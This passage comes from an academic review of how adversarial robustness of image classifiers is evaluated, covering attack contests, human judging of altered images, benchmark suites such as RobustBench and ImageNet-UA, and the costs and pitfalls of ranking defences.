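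The organisers had already warned that a high score might mean little. To demonstrate this, they wrote a trivial defence that completely stopped both pixel attacks. It added a little random noise to each picture, then reported a probability of exactly 1 for the winning class and 0 for the other. The noise kept moving the border that the boundary attack follows, and the rounding hid the small changes in probability that SPSA relies on. The underlying model was no better at recognising birds. The defence did not work against rotations and shifts, because that attack tried every position on its grid.

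Qin and Uesato's entry seems to have been a more serious defence. Its name, LLR_ADV_TRAIN, matches a training method that Qin (2019) designed in *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Linearization* to avoid this kind of false security. The method encourages the loss to change in a nearly straight line around each training picture, so an attack that follows the gradient gets accurate directions. On ImageNet, it kept 47% accuracy under a strong attack limited to 4/255. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so this figure doesn't predict how the entry would have done on birds and bicycles, but it does show that models trained this way can still make many mistakes.

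The perfect score is also based on a limited number of pictures. The boundary attack supplied only 100, and a model that makes no mistakes on 100 pictures could still have an error rate of about 3%. In the full contest, attackers would have had 90 days to find a single mistake.

After this entry, the project page announced that the organisers were checking it with their advisory board and preparing to launch the full contest. The full contest probably never opened. The rules required the organisers to publish defences, attack images and judges' answers regularly, but the project page offers only warm-up scores and still describes the contest as a future event. As of December 2025, the code of Brown and colleagues had not changed since 17 September 2020, although this doesn't prove much by itself because the organisers could have moved the contest elsewhere. The project page doesn't explain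 why the work stopped.

It therefore seems that no determined attacker ever tested the detailed rules for judging attacks. The organisers used the same kind of unanimous vote to choose the dataset's clean photographs, but nobody was trying to get past the judges then.

### The 2021 ImageNet competition

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest that did reach its final stage, held on an Alibaba platform in 2021. Contestants only attacked, and they had no access to the victim models. From each of ImageNet's thousand classes, the organisers chose 15 photographs that the victim models classified correctly, and they used 5,000 photographs in each of three stages.

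In the first stage, contestants could develop their attacks against three networks while a program scored the results. The second stage lasted seven days and used new photographs and three larger networks. The ten top-scoring teams reached the final, along with ten that experts chose from the lower-ranked teams. Finalists submitted their attack programs, which the organisers ran on 5,000 private photographs.

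The winners counted 1,559 teams, but Chen and colleagues report 3,007 submissions from around a hundred teams. The winners' figure probably includes teams that registered but never submitted anything.

People judged only the final. In the first two stages, the score was

$$S = 100 \times A \times \sqrt{1-\frac{\min(F,200)}{200}} \times \sqrt{1-2(P-0.2)}$$

Here $A$ is the attack success rate and $F$ is the Fréchet distance between the original and altered collections. $P$ measures how much each altered picture differs from its original, using a neural network's features. Values of $P$ below 0.2 are raised to 0.2, and values above 0.7 are lowered to 0.7. The organisers included $P$ mainly to stop contestants from submitting unrelated pictures found online.

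This formula strongly favours pictures that stay close to the originals. An attack that fools the model every time, with $F = 100$ and $P = 0.45$, scores 50. One that succeeds 70% of the time but changes the pictures only slightly, with $F = 20$ and $P = 0.2$, scores 66. The formula does not measure whether people still see the original class.

In the final, five people compared each altered picture that had fooled the model with its original. They voted on whether its meaning had changed, and rated its quality on a five-point scale. The final score added up the results for all the pictures that fooled the model:

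$$\text{Score} = \sum S_s \times \frac{S_q}{5}$$

$S_s$ is 1 if the majority thought the meaning was the same and 0 otherwise, and $S_q$ is the average quality rating. A picture that kept its meaning and had perfect quality earned one point, so the maximum was 5,000. (The published description lists level 1 as the best quality, but the formula only makes sense if 5 is the best, which is how the winners read it.)

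Unlike the bird-or-bicycle contest, this one required only three of five judges to agree, and if they didn't, the attacker lost only the points for that picture. The judges also saw the original beside the altered picture, so an image could pass even if people could not have named its class from the altered version alone.

### How the scoring shaped the winning attacks

The table includes the reported results and some figures calculated from them. The average quality covers only pictures that fooled the model, and pictures whose meaning had changed count as zero. A team's success rate in the final is its final score divided by 1,000 times this average.

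| Team | Success, stage 1 | Success, stage 2 | Success, final | Average quality | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 87.0% | 82.8% | 77.5% | 2.85 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 46.1% | 76.0% | at least 92% | 2.1 to 2.3 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 92.8% | 76.6% | – | – | 1,861 |
| Advers | 95.1% | 80.0% | 95.5% | 1.90 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 78.3% | 80.0% | 78.4% | 2.30 | 1,805 |

Human ratings clearly affected the ranking. Advers fooled the final model on far more pictures than AdvRandom did, but came fourth because its pictures looked worse or more often changed their meaning.

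The average scores don't show whether a team's images lost points for low quality or for changed meaning. An average of 1.90 could come from images that nearly all kept their meaning but had a quality of about 2, or from images with a quality of 3, more than a third of which had changed their meaning. For thousands of images, the organisers collected five votes each on whether the meaning had changed, but their report doesn't give the share that kept their meaning for any team.

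AdvRandom's winning method was, surprisingly, a pixel attack with a budget. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, explain how they chose a separate budget for each picture:

1. Alter the picture to fool one group of networks, changing each pixel value by at most 4 of 255 levels.
2. Show the result to a validation group of networks. If they give the correct class a probability below 1%, stop.
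3. Otherwise, raise the limit to 6 levels and try again, then to 8, 12, 16, 32 and finally 64.

A picture that is easy to misclassify gets only a faint change, while a difficult one may be visibly damaged. This loses fewer quality points than allowing the same large change to every picture.

Advers and fangzheng00 also limited how much each pixel value could change, Advers to 32 levels and fangzheng00 to 16. GoodAdv mostly changed fine detail, to which people are less sensitive. DemiguiseWoo penalised its attack for moving too far from the original. None of the five recoloured objects or generated new pictures, although the contest's name and stated purpose encouraged large, visible changes.

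Contestants seem to have entered small pixel changes mainly because of the scoring. The Advers team reported trying many kinds of attack in the first stage and choosing small pixel changes because they got higher automatic scores. Liu and colleagues entered their pixel attack even though they also had one without a pixel limit, GA-DMI-FSA, which Fazlija and colleagues later tested in SCOOTER. Deducting points for distance from the original gives contestants little reason to submit unrestricted attacks, so a contest for such attacks should avoid it, at least until people have judged whether the picture kept its class.

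### A contest that went looking for ambiguous pictures

From January to April 2021, participants in the CATS4ML contest searched Open Images, a collection of about nine million photographs, for ones that a program had labelled wrongly. They could choose from 23 labels, including "bird", "muffin", "athlete" and "Thanksgiving". They did not alter the photographs. Finding existing errors in this way is close to what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack.

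The organisers viewed unclear pictures differently from Brown and colleagues. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* (2021) argues that benchmarks contain too few ambiguous real-world examples, which hides failures that developers don't know about. The organisers therefore kept these pictures and tried to find out why people disagreed about them.

In *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024), ten people submitted 10,668 different pairs of a picture and a label. Nineteen raters in the United States, India and Canada then judged whether each label applied, answering yes, no or unsure. In a second round, 14 other raters saw the machine's answer for 8,326 of the pairs and said whether it was correct. A pair got a clear verdict if at least 66% of the raters agreed on yes or no.

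Even with this many raters, 38.5% of the pairs had no clear verdict. Of the rest, 72.8% had fooled at least one of six image models, and 10.8% had fooled all six. If the organisers had accepted participants' judgement that a model was wrong, they would have counted thousands of pairs as errors even though the raters could not agree on them.

The bird pictures help explain Brown and colleagues' ban on drawings and toys. Of the 2,781 pairs with the label "bird", 52% were ambiguous, compared with 8% for "chopsticks". People disagreed about paintings, a sports team's bird mascot and a whole roast chicken. For one drawing, 67% of American raters accepted the label, 60% of Canadian raters rejected it, and all the Indian raters were unsure. A panel from one country could have been confident about a picture that divided people elsewhere.

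The wording of the question also mattered. Between the two rounds, 35.8% of the pairs changed verdict, although only 15 pairs switched directly between yes and no. The raters' agreement fell from 0.47 in the first round to 0.20 in the second, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of this drop was to be expected, because the second round had different raters and left out many of the easier pairs. But deciding whether a machine is right is a slightly different task from saying what a picture shows, and a contest should ask judges what the picture shows without revealing the model's answer.

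Other organisers have given partial credit instead of a yes-or-no verdict. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) describes a contest in which participants looked for harmless-looking requests that made an image generator produce harmful pictures. Five people checked each entry, which earned 0.2 points for each checker who found the request safe and the picture unsafe. A similar rule for classifiers would give an attack 0.6 points if three of five judges saw the original class. This would suit a ranking of attackers, but the bird-or-bicycle contest needed a definite answer because under its rules a defence was either broken or unbroken.

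Some contests still rely on automatic scores. In a face-recognition contest that Adversa AI prepared, participants altered photographs to make a system identify a different person. The contest scored entries on their similarity to the original photograph and on the system's confidence. Neither score would necessarily have revealed whether an altered face had also started to look like the other person to human viewers.

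## How can defences be compared when attacks have no fixed limit?

A ranking of defences is only fair if they all take the same test. For small pixel changes, the test that researchers use most is RobustBench, according to Bunzel. Its pixel limit defines a set $S(x)$ of permitted versions of each test image $x$. A model's true robust accuracy on $n$ images is

$$R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x' \in S(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y_i\big]$$

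The bracket equals 1 if the model $f$ gives the label $y_i$ and 0 if it doesn't, so an image counts only if the model labels every permitted version of it correctly.

With a fixed set, every defence faces the same permitted changes. A computer can score the defences because the benchmark's designers assume that every image in the set keeps its label. No attack tries every permitted image, so each one gives an upper limit on $R$. If one attack leaves a model at 80% and another finds further errors that bring it down to 71%, the true figure is at most 71%, and later attacks can only lower this limit.

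Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences in 2020. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. The organisers of the *RobustBench* (2020) leaderboard also welcome attacks that outsiders have adapted to a particular defence.

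For an unrestricted attack, $S(x)$ would have to contain every image that people would label $y$. Nobody can list that set, so each attack searches a different part of it, for example by recolouring or redrawing images. Even the same attack may change images by different amounts for different defences, since many attack programs stop as soon as the model makes a mistake. Automatic scoring is also unreliable, because the original label may no longer be right.

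The rule about stronger attacks still partly holds. Once people have confirmed that a model misclassified a clear picture, the error stands, so a defence's list of confirmed errors can only grow. But a score that nobody has checked can fall just because the new attack makes more pictures unrecognisable, and a human check will then raise it again. The length of the list also depends on how hard people have tried to break the defence. A defence that twenty teams have attacked will probably have more confirmed errors than one that a single team attacked for an afternoon.

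### A ranking that reverses

Suppose a researcher makes 100 attempts against each of two defences, and people then label the images that fooled them.

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Images that fooled the model | 40 | 35 |
| Of these, valid | 30 | 33 |
| Accuracy before the human check | 60% | 65% |
| Confirmed errors per 100 attempts | 30 | 33 |
| Accuracy without the invalid images | 66.7% | 66.3% |

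B leads by five points before the human check, but A has fewer confirmed errors after it. The last row removes the invalid images from the test, as Bartoldson and colleagues did for CIFAR-10. This gives A 60 correct answers out of 90 and B 65 out of 98, so A is still slightly ahead.

A reversal like this could happen if A is the more robust model, because invalid images tend to make up a larger share of a robust model's apparent failures. Here, ten of A's 40 apparent failures are invalid images, compared with two of B's 35.

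Let $F$ be the number of images that fool a defence and $v$ the share of them that are valid. If A has more raw failures than B, the human check reverses the order when

$$\frac{F_A}{F_B} < \frac{v_B}{v_A}$$

Here the left side is 1.14 and the right side 1.26. The two certified digit classifiers that Song and colleagues attacked had validity rates of 86.6% and 88.8%, a ratio of only 1.03, so a check would have changed the order only if their failure counts were almost equal. A researcher who can't afford to label everything can use this as a rough guide. If every validity rate is at least 85%, the right side is at most 1.18, and a defence with 20% more raw failures than another will also have more confirmed ones. (This ignores images that changed class without changing the model's answer.)

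Neither lead in the table would be convincing with only 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the 95% margin of error on the three-point difference in confirmed errors is about 13 points. At the same rates, shrinking the margin to three points would take around 1,840 attempts against each defence, and people would have to label about 1,400 images.

### Why surviving a test proves little

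Suppose a model makes no mistakes on $n$ randomly drawn images. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 random images, its failure rate is probably below 0.1%. But this estimate applies only to images from the same source. A model that fails on one image in a million will pass the test 99.7% of the time, yet an attacker needs only one such image and can search for it.

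In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) built image changes with many adjustable settings, such as the brightness of each snowflake in artificial snow. They compared accuracy under random settings with accuracy under settings that a gradient search had chosen to fool the model. The table gives the average accuracy of three versions of ResNet-50 on eight such changes under both kinds of settings.

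| Training of the ResNet-50 | Random settings | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| Against attacks with a Euclidean limit | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| Against attacks with a limit per pixel value | 40.6% | 10.0% |

The ordinary network is the best of the three on random images and the worst against a search. Even many random tries are a weaker attack than a search. In another test, trying 1,000 random settings per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient search reduced it to 7.2%.

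A gradient search can also get stuck. Kaufmann and colleagues attacked DINOv2, a large network pretrained on unlabelled images, with a standard method that takes repeated gradient steps. DINOv2 kept 15.3% accuracy at a limit of 4/255. Quadrupling the limit from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered its accuracy only from 16.7% to 14.4%, which was a warning sign because an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell from 46.8% to 23.9%. Under AutoAttack, DINOv2's accuracy dropped to 0.0% at all three limits, while the ResNet-50's accuracy at 4/255 was only about five points lower than under the first attack.

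*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how researchers broke defences with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence. In one study, ten proposed methods for detecting attack images failed. Seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference had only made the gradients hard to follow, and all seven failed once attackers worked around this. Researchers in a later study broke all 13 defences they examined. Most of this work concerned small pixel changes, which give the attacker far less freedom than an unrestricted attack does.

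### What it costs to keep a ranking up to date

Fazlija and colleagues estimate that one SCOOTER study costs about £215. At that price, testing six attacks on ten defences would take 60 studies and cost £12,900. Adding an eleventh defence would cost another £1,290, while testing a seventh attack on the original ten defences would cost another £2,150.

That money would pay for realism ratings, but a ranking by confirmed errors needs labels. Kaufmann and colleagues paid their raters five cents per label and had four people label each image. At that rate, 500 images for each of the 60 combinations would cost $6,000. A research group could afford this once, but whenever someone improves an attack or changes a defence, the people running the ranking have to pay for new labels and wait for them.

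Labelling one set of attack images and giving it to every defence would be much cheaper, but an image made to fool one model often doesn't fool another. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on 1,000 photographs with their eight kinds of change.

| Model | Accuracy on images made against ResNet-50 | Accuracy on images made against the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 67.7% | 12.2% |
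| ViT-small | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| Swin-small, adversarially trained | 50.4% | 21.4% |

The adversarially trained network ranks last on the shared images, although it's the most robust when the attacker targets each model directly. A shared set is a reasonable test for an attacker who can experiment only on somebody else's model. To test a defence against an attacker who has access to it, the researcher needs new images, which also need new labels.

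### Fixed suites of unforeseen attacks

Kaufmann and colleagues intended their image changes as a benchmark, called ImageNet-UA. It contains 19 attacks, of which eight form the core test. Besides the snow attack, for example, one warps the picture, one covers it with a pattern like wood grain and one alters it in the compressed form that JPEG files use. Each attack has a limit $\varepsilon_A$ on how far its settings may move. A model's score is its average accuracy over the eight core attacks:

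$$\mathrm{UA2}(f) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{A} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_A, f)$$

The attacker has full access to the model, and the defender may not train on the attacks in the test. This restriction is meant to imitate a defender who can't foresee the next attack. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation.

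The scores differ considerably from those for small pixel changes.

| Model | Small pixel changes (4/255) | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 15.3% | 27.7% |
| ViT-base, trained against a limit per pixel value | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ResNet-50, trained against a Euclidean limit | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ResNet-50, trained against a limit per pixel value | 38.9% | 10.0% |

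The two versions of ResNet-50 swap places between the columns. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that the usual limit per pixel value may be misleading for training and testing, and they recommend the Euclidean limit as a stronger starting point. Their own results make this case look weaker, because almost the whole gap comes from the JPEG attack, on which the two networks scored 39.7% and 6.9%. They averaged 10.2% and 10.4% on the other seven attacks, so the order would change back if the suite left out JPEG. DINOv2's first place is also uncertain, because the core attacks use the same kind of gradient search that had overestimated its resistance to small pixel changes.

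The earlier version of the paper, by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), instead divided a model's accuracy under each attack by the accuracy of networks trained against that attack. This makes scores on easy and hard attacks more comparable, but it requires a lot of extra training. In that version, raising the limit on changes to each pixel value during training from 4 to 32 levels increased the score against the same kind of attack from 72.1 to 88.1, but lowered the average over six unforeseen attacks from 42.3 to 31.8, a drop that a developer testing only against the training attack would have missed.

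An average also hides the weakness an attacker would choose. Suppose one model is 60% accurate under each of eight attacks, while another is 80% accurate under seven of them and always wrong under the eighth. The second has the better average, 70%, but is useless against anyone who finds the eighth attack. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) reports average and worst-case scores for 16 defences, using nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Average robustness had improved over time, but every model did worse than random guessing under its worst attack.

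Kaufmann and colleagues also had four people label each altered image. Each rater chose a label from a list or marked the image as too corrupted, and a majority vote decided. People were right on 95.4% of the clean images and 91.2% of the altered ones. (The figures for the eight attacks average 90.8%.) Accuracy was lowest, at 80.2%, for an attack that imitates a faulty screen, and 16% of its images were too corrupted to label. So most images kept their class, and invalid images can't explain the models' low scores. But raters were told that one of the labels was present and asked to avoid the "corrupted" option unless necessary, which probably raised the figures a little. The study also gives a single rate for each attack, not one for each defence, so it couldn't detect a reversal like the one between A and B.

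A suite makes defences comparable by restoring fixed limits, which apply to effects such as snow and wood grain instead of to pixel values. Kaufmann and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that rely on image generators, partly because the changes these attacks make are often hard to bound. The suite therefore omits most of what an unrestricted attacker could do, although it covers a wider range of changes than RobustBench. Its attacks also remain unforeseen only if developers follow the rule against training on them.

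Attackers in a contest can adapt to each defence, which a suite can't do, but the bird-or-bicycle rules would only have divided defences into broken and unbroken. If attackers broke all ten defences in a contest, the result wouldn't show which was best.

### Images on which two models disagree

Another way to compare two models is to look for pictures on which they give different answers and ask people which one is right. The generated pictures on which Reznik and colleagues tested four adversarially trained classifiers came from such a search. For each of the six pairs of models, they assigned one class to each model, such as "lion" to the first and "race car" to the second, and looked for an image $x$ that minimised

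$$-\log f_1(\text{lion} \mid x) - \log f_2(\text{race car} \mid x)$$

If each model gives its assigned class a probability of 90%, this comes to 0.21. If the first gives "lion" 99% but the second gives "race car" only 1%, it comes to 4.6. The search therefore favours pictures that the two models confidently assign to different classes. It used only the models' probabilities, not their gradients, so a defence couldn't block the search by obscuring its gradients.

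Reznik and colleagues used eight classes, four of animals and four of vehicles, which allow 56 ordered pairs. For each of the six pairs of models and each ordered pair of classes, they ran the search at least eight times and kept the three images on which the less confident model was most confident. This gave $6 \times 56 \times 3 = 1{,}008$ images.

They recruited 64 people through Prolific and excluded four for careless answers. Each of the remaining 60 judged 168 images without a time limit, choosing between the two assigned classes and saying whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

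| Who predicts a person's answer | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Each of the four models, on images made with it | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The majority of the other people, on the same images | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Each of the four models, on images made with two other models | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust models, average over all images | 67.3% |

Even when all ten people who judged a picture gave the same answer, the four models matched it only 45% to 55% of the time, so the low scores in the first row don't come from confusing pictures. For answers that people were certain about, the models matched 48% to 53% of the time, while the majority answer among the other people matched about 93% of the time.

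The four models' scores had to average 50% because the two models in a pair always give opposite answers, but individual scores could be higher or lower. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who judged the pictures much as one of the models did, that model scored between 85% and 88%. The other three would have averaged about 38%.

The search keeps only pictures that the two models label differently, so a model that scores 50% on them isn't necessarily wrong on half of all pictures. Suppose two models each agree with people on 95 of 100 ordinary pictures and make their five mistakes on different ones. They disagree on ten pictures, and each is right on five of them, so both score 50%. Two equally poor models would also score 50%. If one model instead makes two mistakes and the other eight, again on different pictures, their overall accuracies are 98% and 92%, but their scores on the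 ten disputed pictures are 80% and 20%. Disputed pictures are therefore an efficient way to tell which model is better, since people don't have to label the 90 pictures that both models get right. However, the comparison misses mistakes that both models share, such as calling a bird a bicycle, because the judges never see those pictures.

The 17 further models had an easier test, because nobody had searched for pictures that would mislead them in particular, so their 67.3% can't be compared with the 50% of the targeted models. It was still 14 points below the agreement between individual people. (The participants had to pick one of two classes and couldn't answer "neither".)

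Reznik and colleagues also checked whether models with higher robust accuracy under small pixel changes agreed better with people, and found no sign that they did. The rank correlations between agreement and a model's size, clean accuracy and robust accuracy ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. But with only 17 models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.49 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link.

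The method would suit a ranking better than most. Participants earned $12 an hour for about 20 minutes each, which came to roughly $256 in total before fees. Ten defences make 45 pairs. With 168 images per pair and ten answers per image, the ranking would need 450 people and about $1,800, and each additional defence would cost around $400. All defences would have to be included in the pairings, so that each faced images made against it. The ranking would still be relative, so a defence could rise because a weak newcomer joined. The results could also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

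### Is robustness without limits too vague to measure?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research on attacks has moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They mainly discuss language models, but use norm-bounded attacks on images as their example of a well-defined problem. They point out that even this simplified problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. They see little hope for problems in which nobody can say precisely which attacks count if researchers can't make progress on this one.

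They don't want researchers to stop studying realistic attacks, but they ask them to state whether a paper is meant to expose a real security problem or to improve scientific understanding. They accept a vague goal in work that exposes a security problem if the harm is clear. For work meant to improve understanding, they recommend narrow problems with formal definitions.

The opposing view is that a precise benchmark can measure the wrong thing. Kang and colleagues object that researchers treat a score against small pixel changes as a comprehensive measure of robustness when it covers only a narrow part. Gilmer and colleagues had earlier found no compelling case of a real attacker who needed the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original. Rando and colleagues themselves present a version of this view, in which problems look harder now because researchers have finally turned to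 real security.

The disagreement is partly about whether resistance to small changes is necessary. Rando and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient, while Kaufmann and colleagues say it isn't necessary for unforeseen robustness. Both can be right, because a model that no image could fool would also have to withstand tiny changes, but a model can do fairly well on a test suite of snow, warping and wood grain effects and still fail completely on tiny changes, as ConvNeXt-V2-large did.

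The pessimism of Rando and colleagues applies less fully to image classifiers than to language models. A classifier has a fixed list of answers, an attacker can follow its gradients, and people mostly agree on the right label for clear pictures. A researcher can therefore compare two defences against a specific attack by counting confirmed errors, though people must be paid to check the images. Robustness to unrestricted attacks can't be measured as a single quantity, since the results depend on which attacks someone thought of and how long they searched.

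The best kind of test depends on why someone is evaluating a defence. The reasons Carlini and colleagues list include protecting against an actual attacker and measuring the progress of machines, which resist these attacks much less well than people do. A company that wants protection has little use for a ranking and should look for errors using whatever attacks its adversaries could use. Someone measuring progress over time needs a test that stays the same, but it can allow a broader range of changes than a limit of 8/255 per pixel value does. For example, a benchmark could allow combinations of rotation, blur and brightness over the range in which nearly everyone still recognises the object, with a new attack run against each defence and people labelling a random sample of the results. The ranking would hold only for those changes, but attackers can make them with any photo editor.
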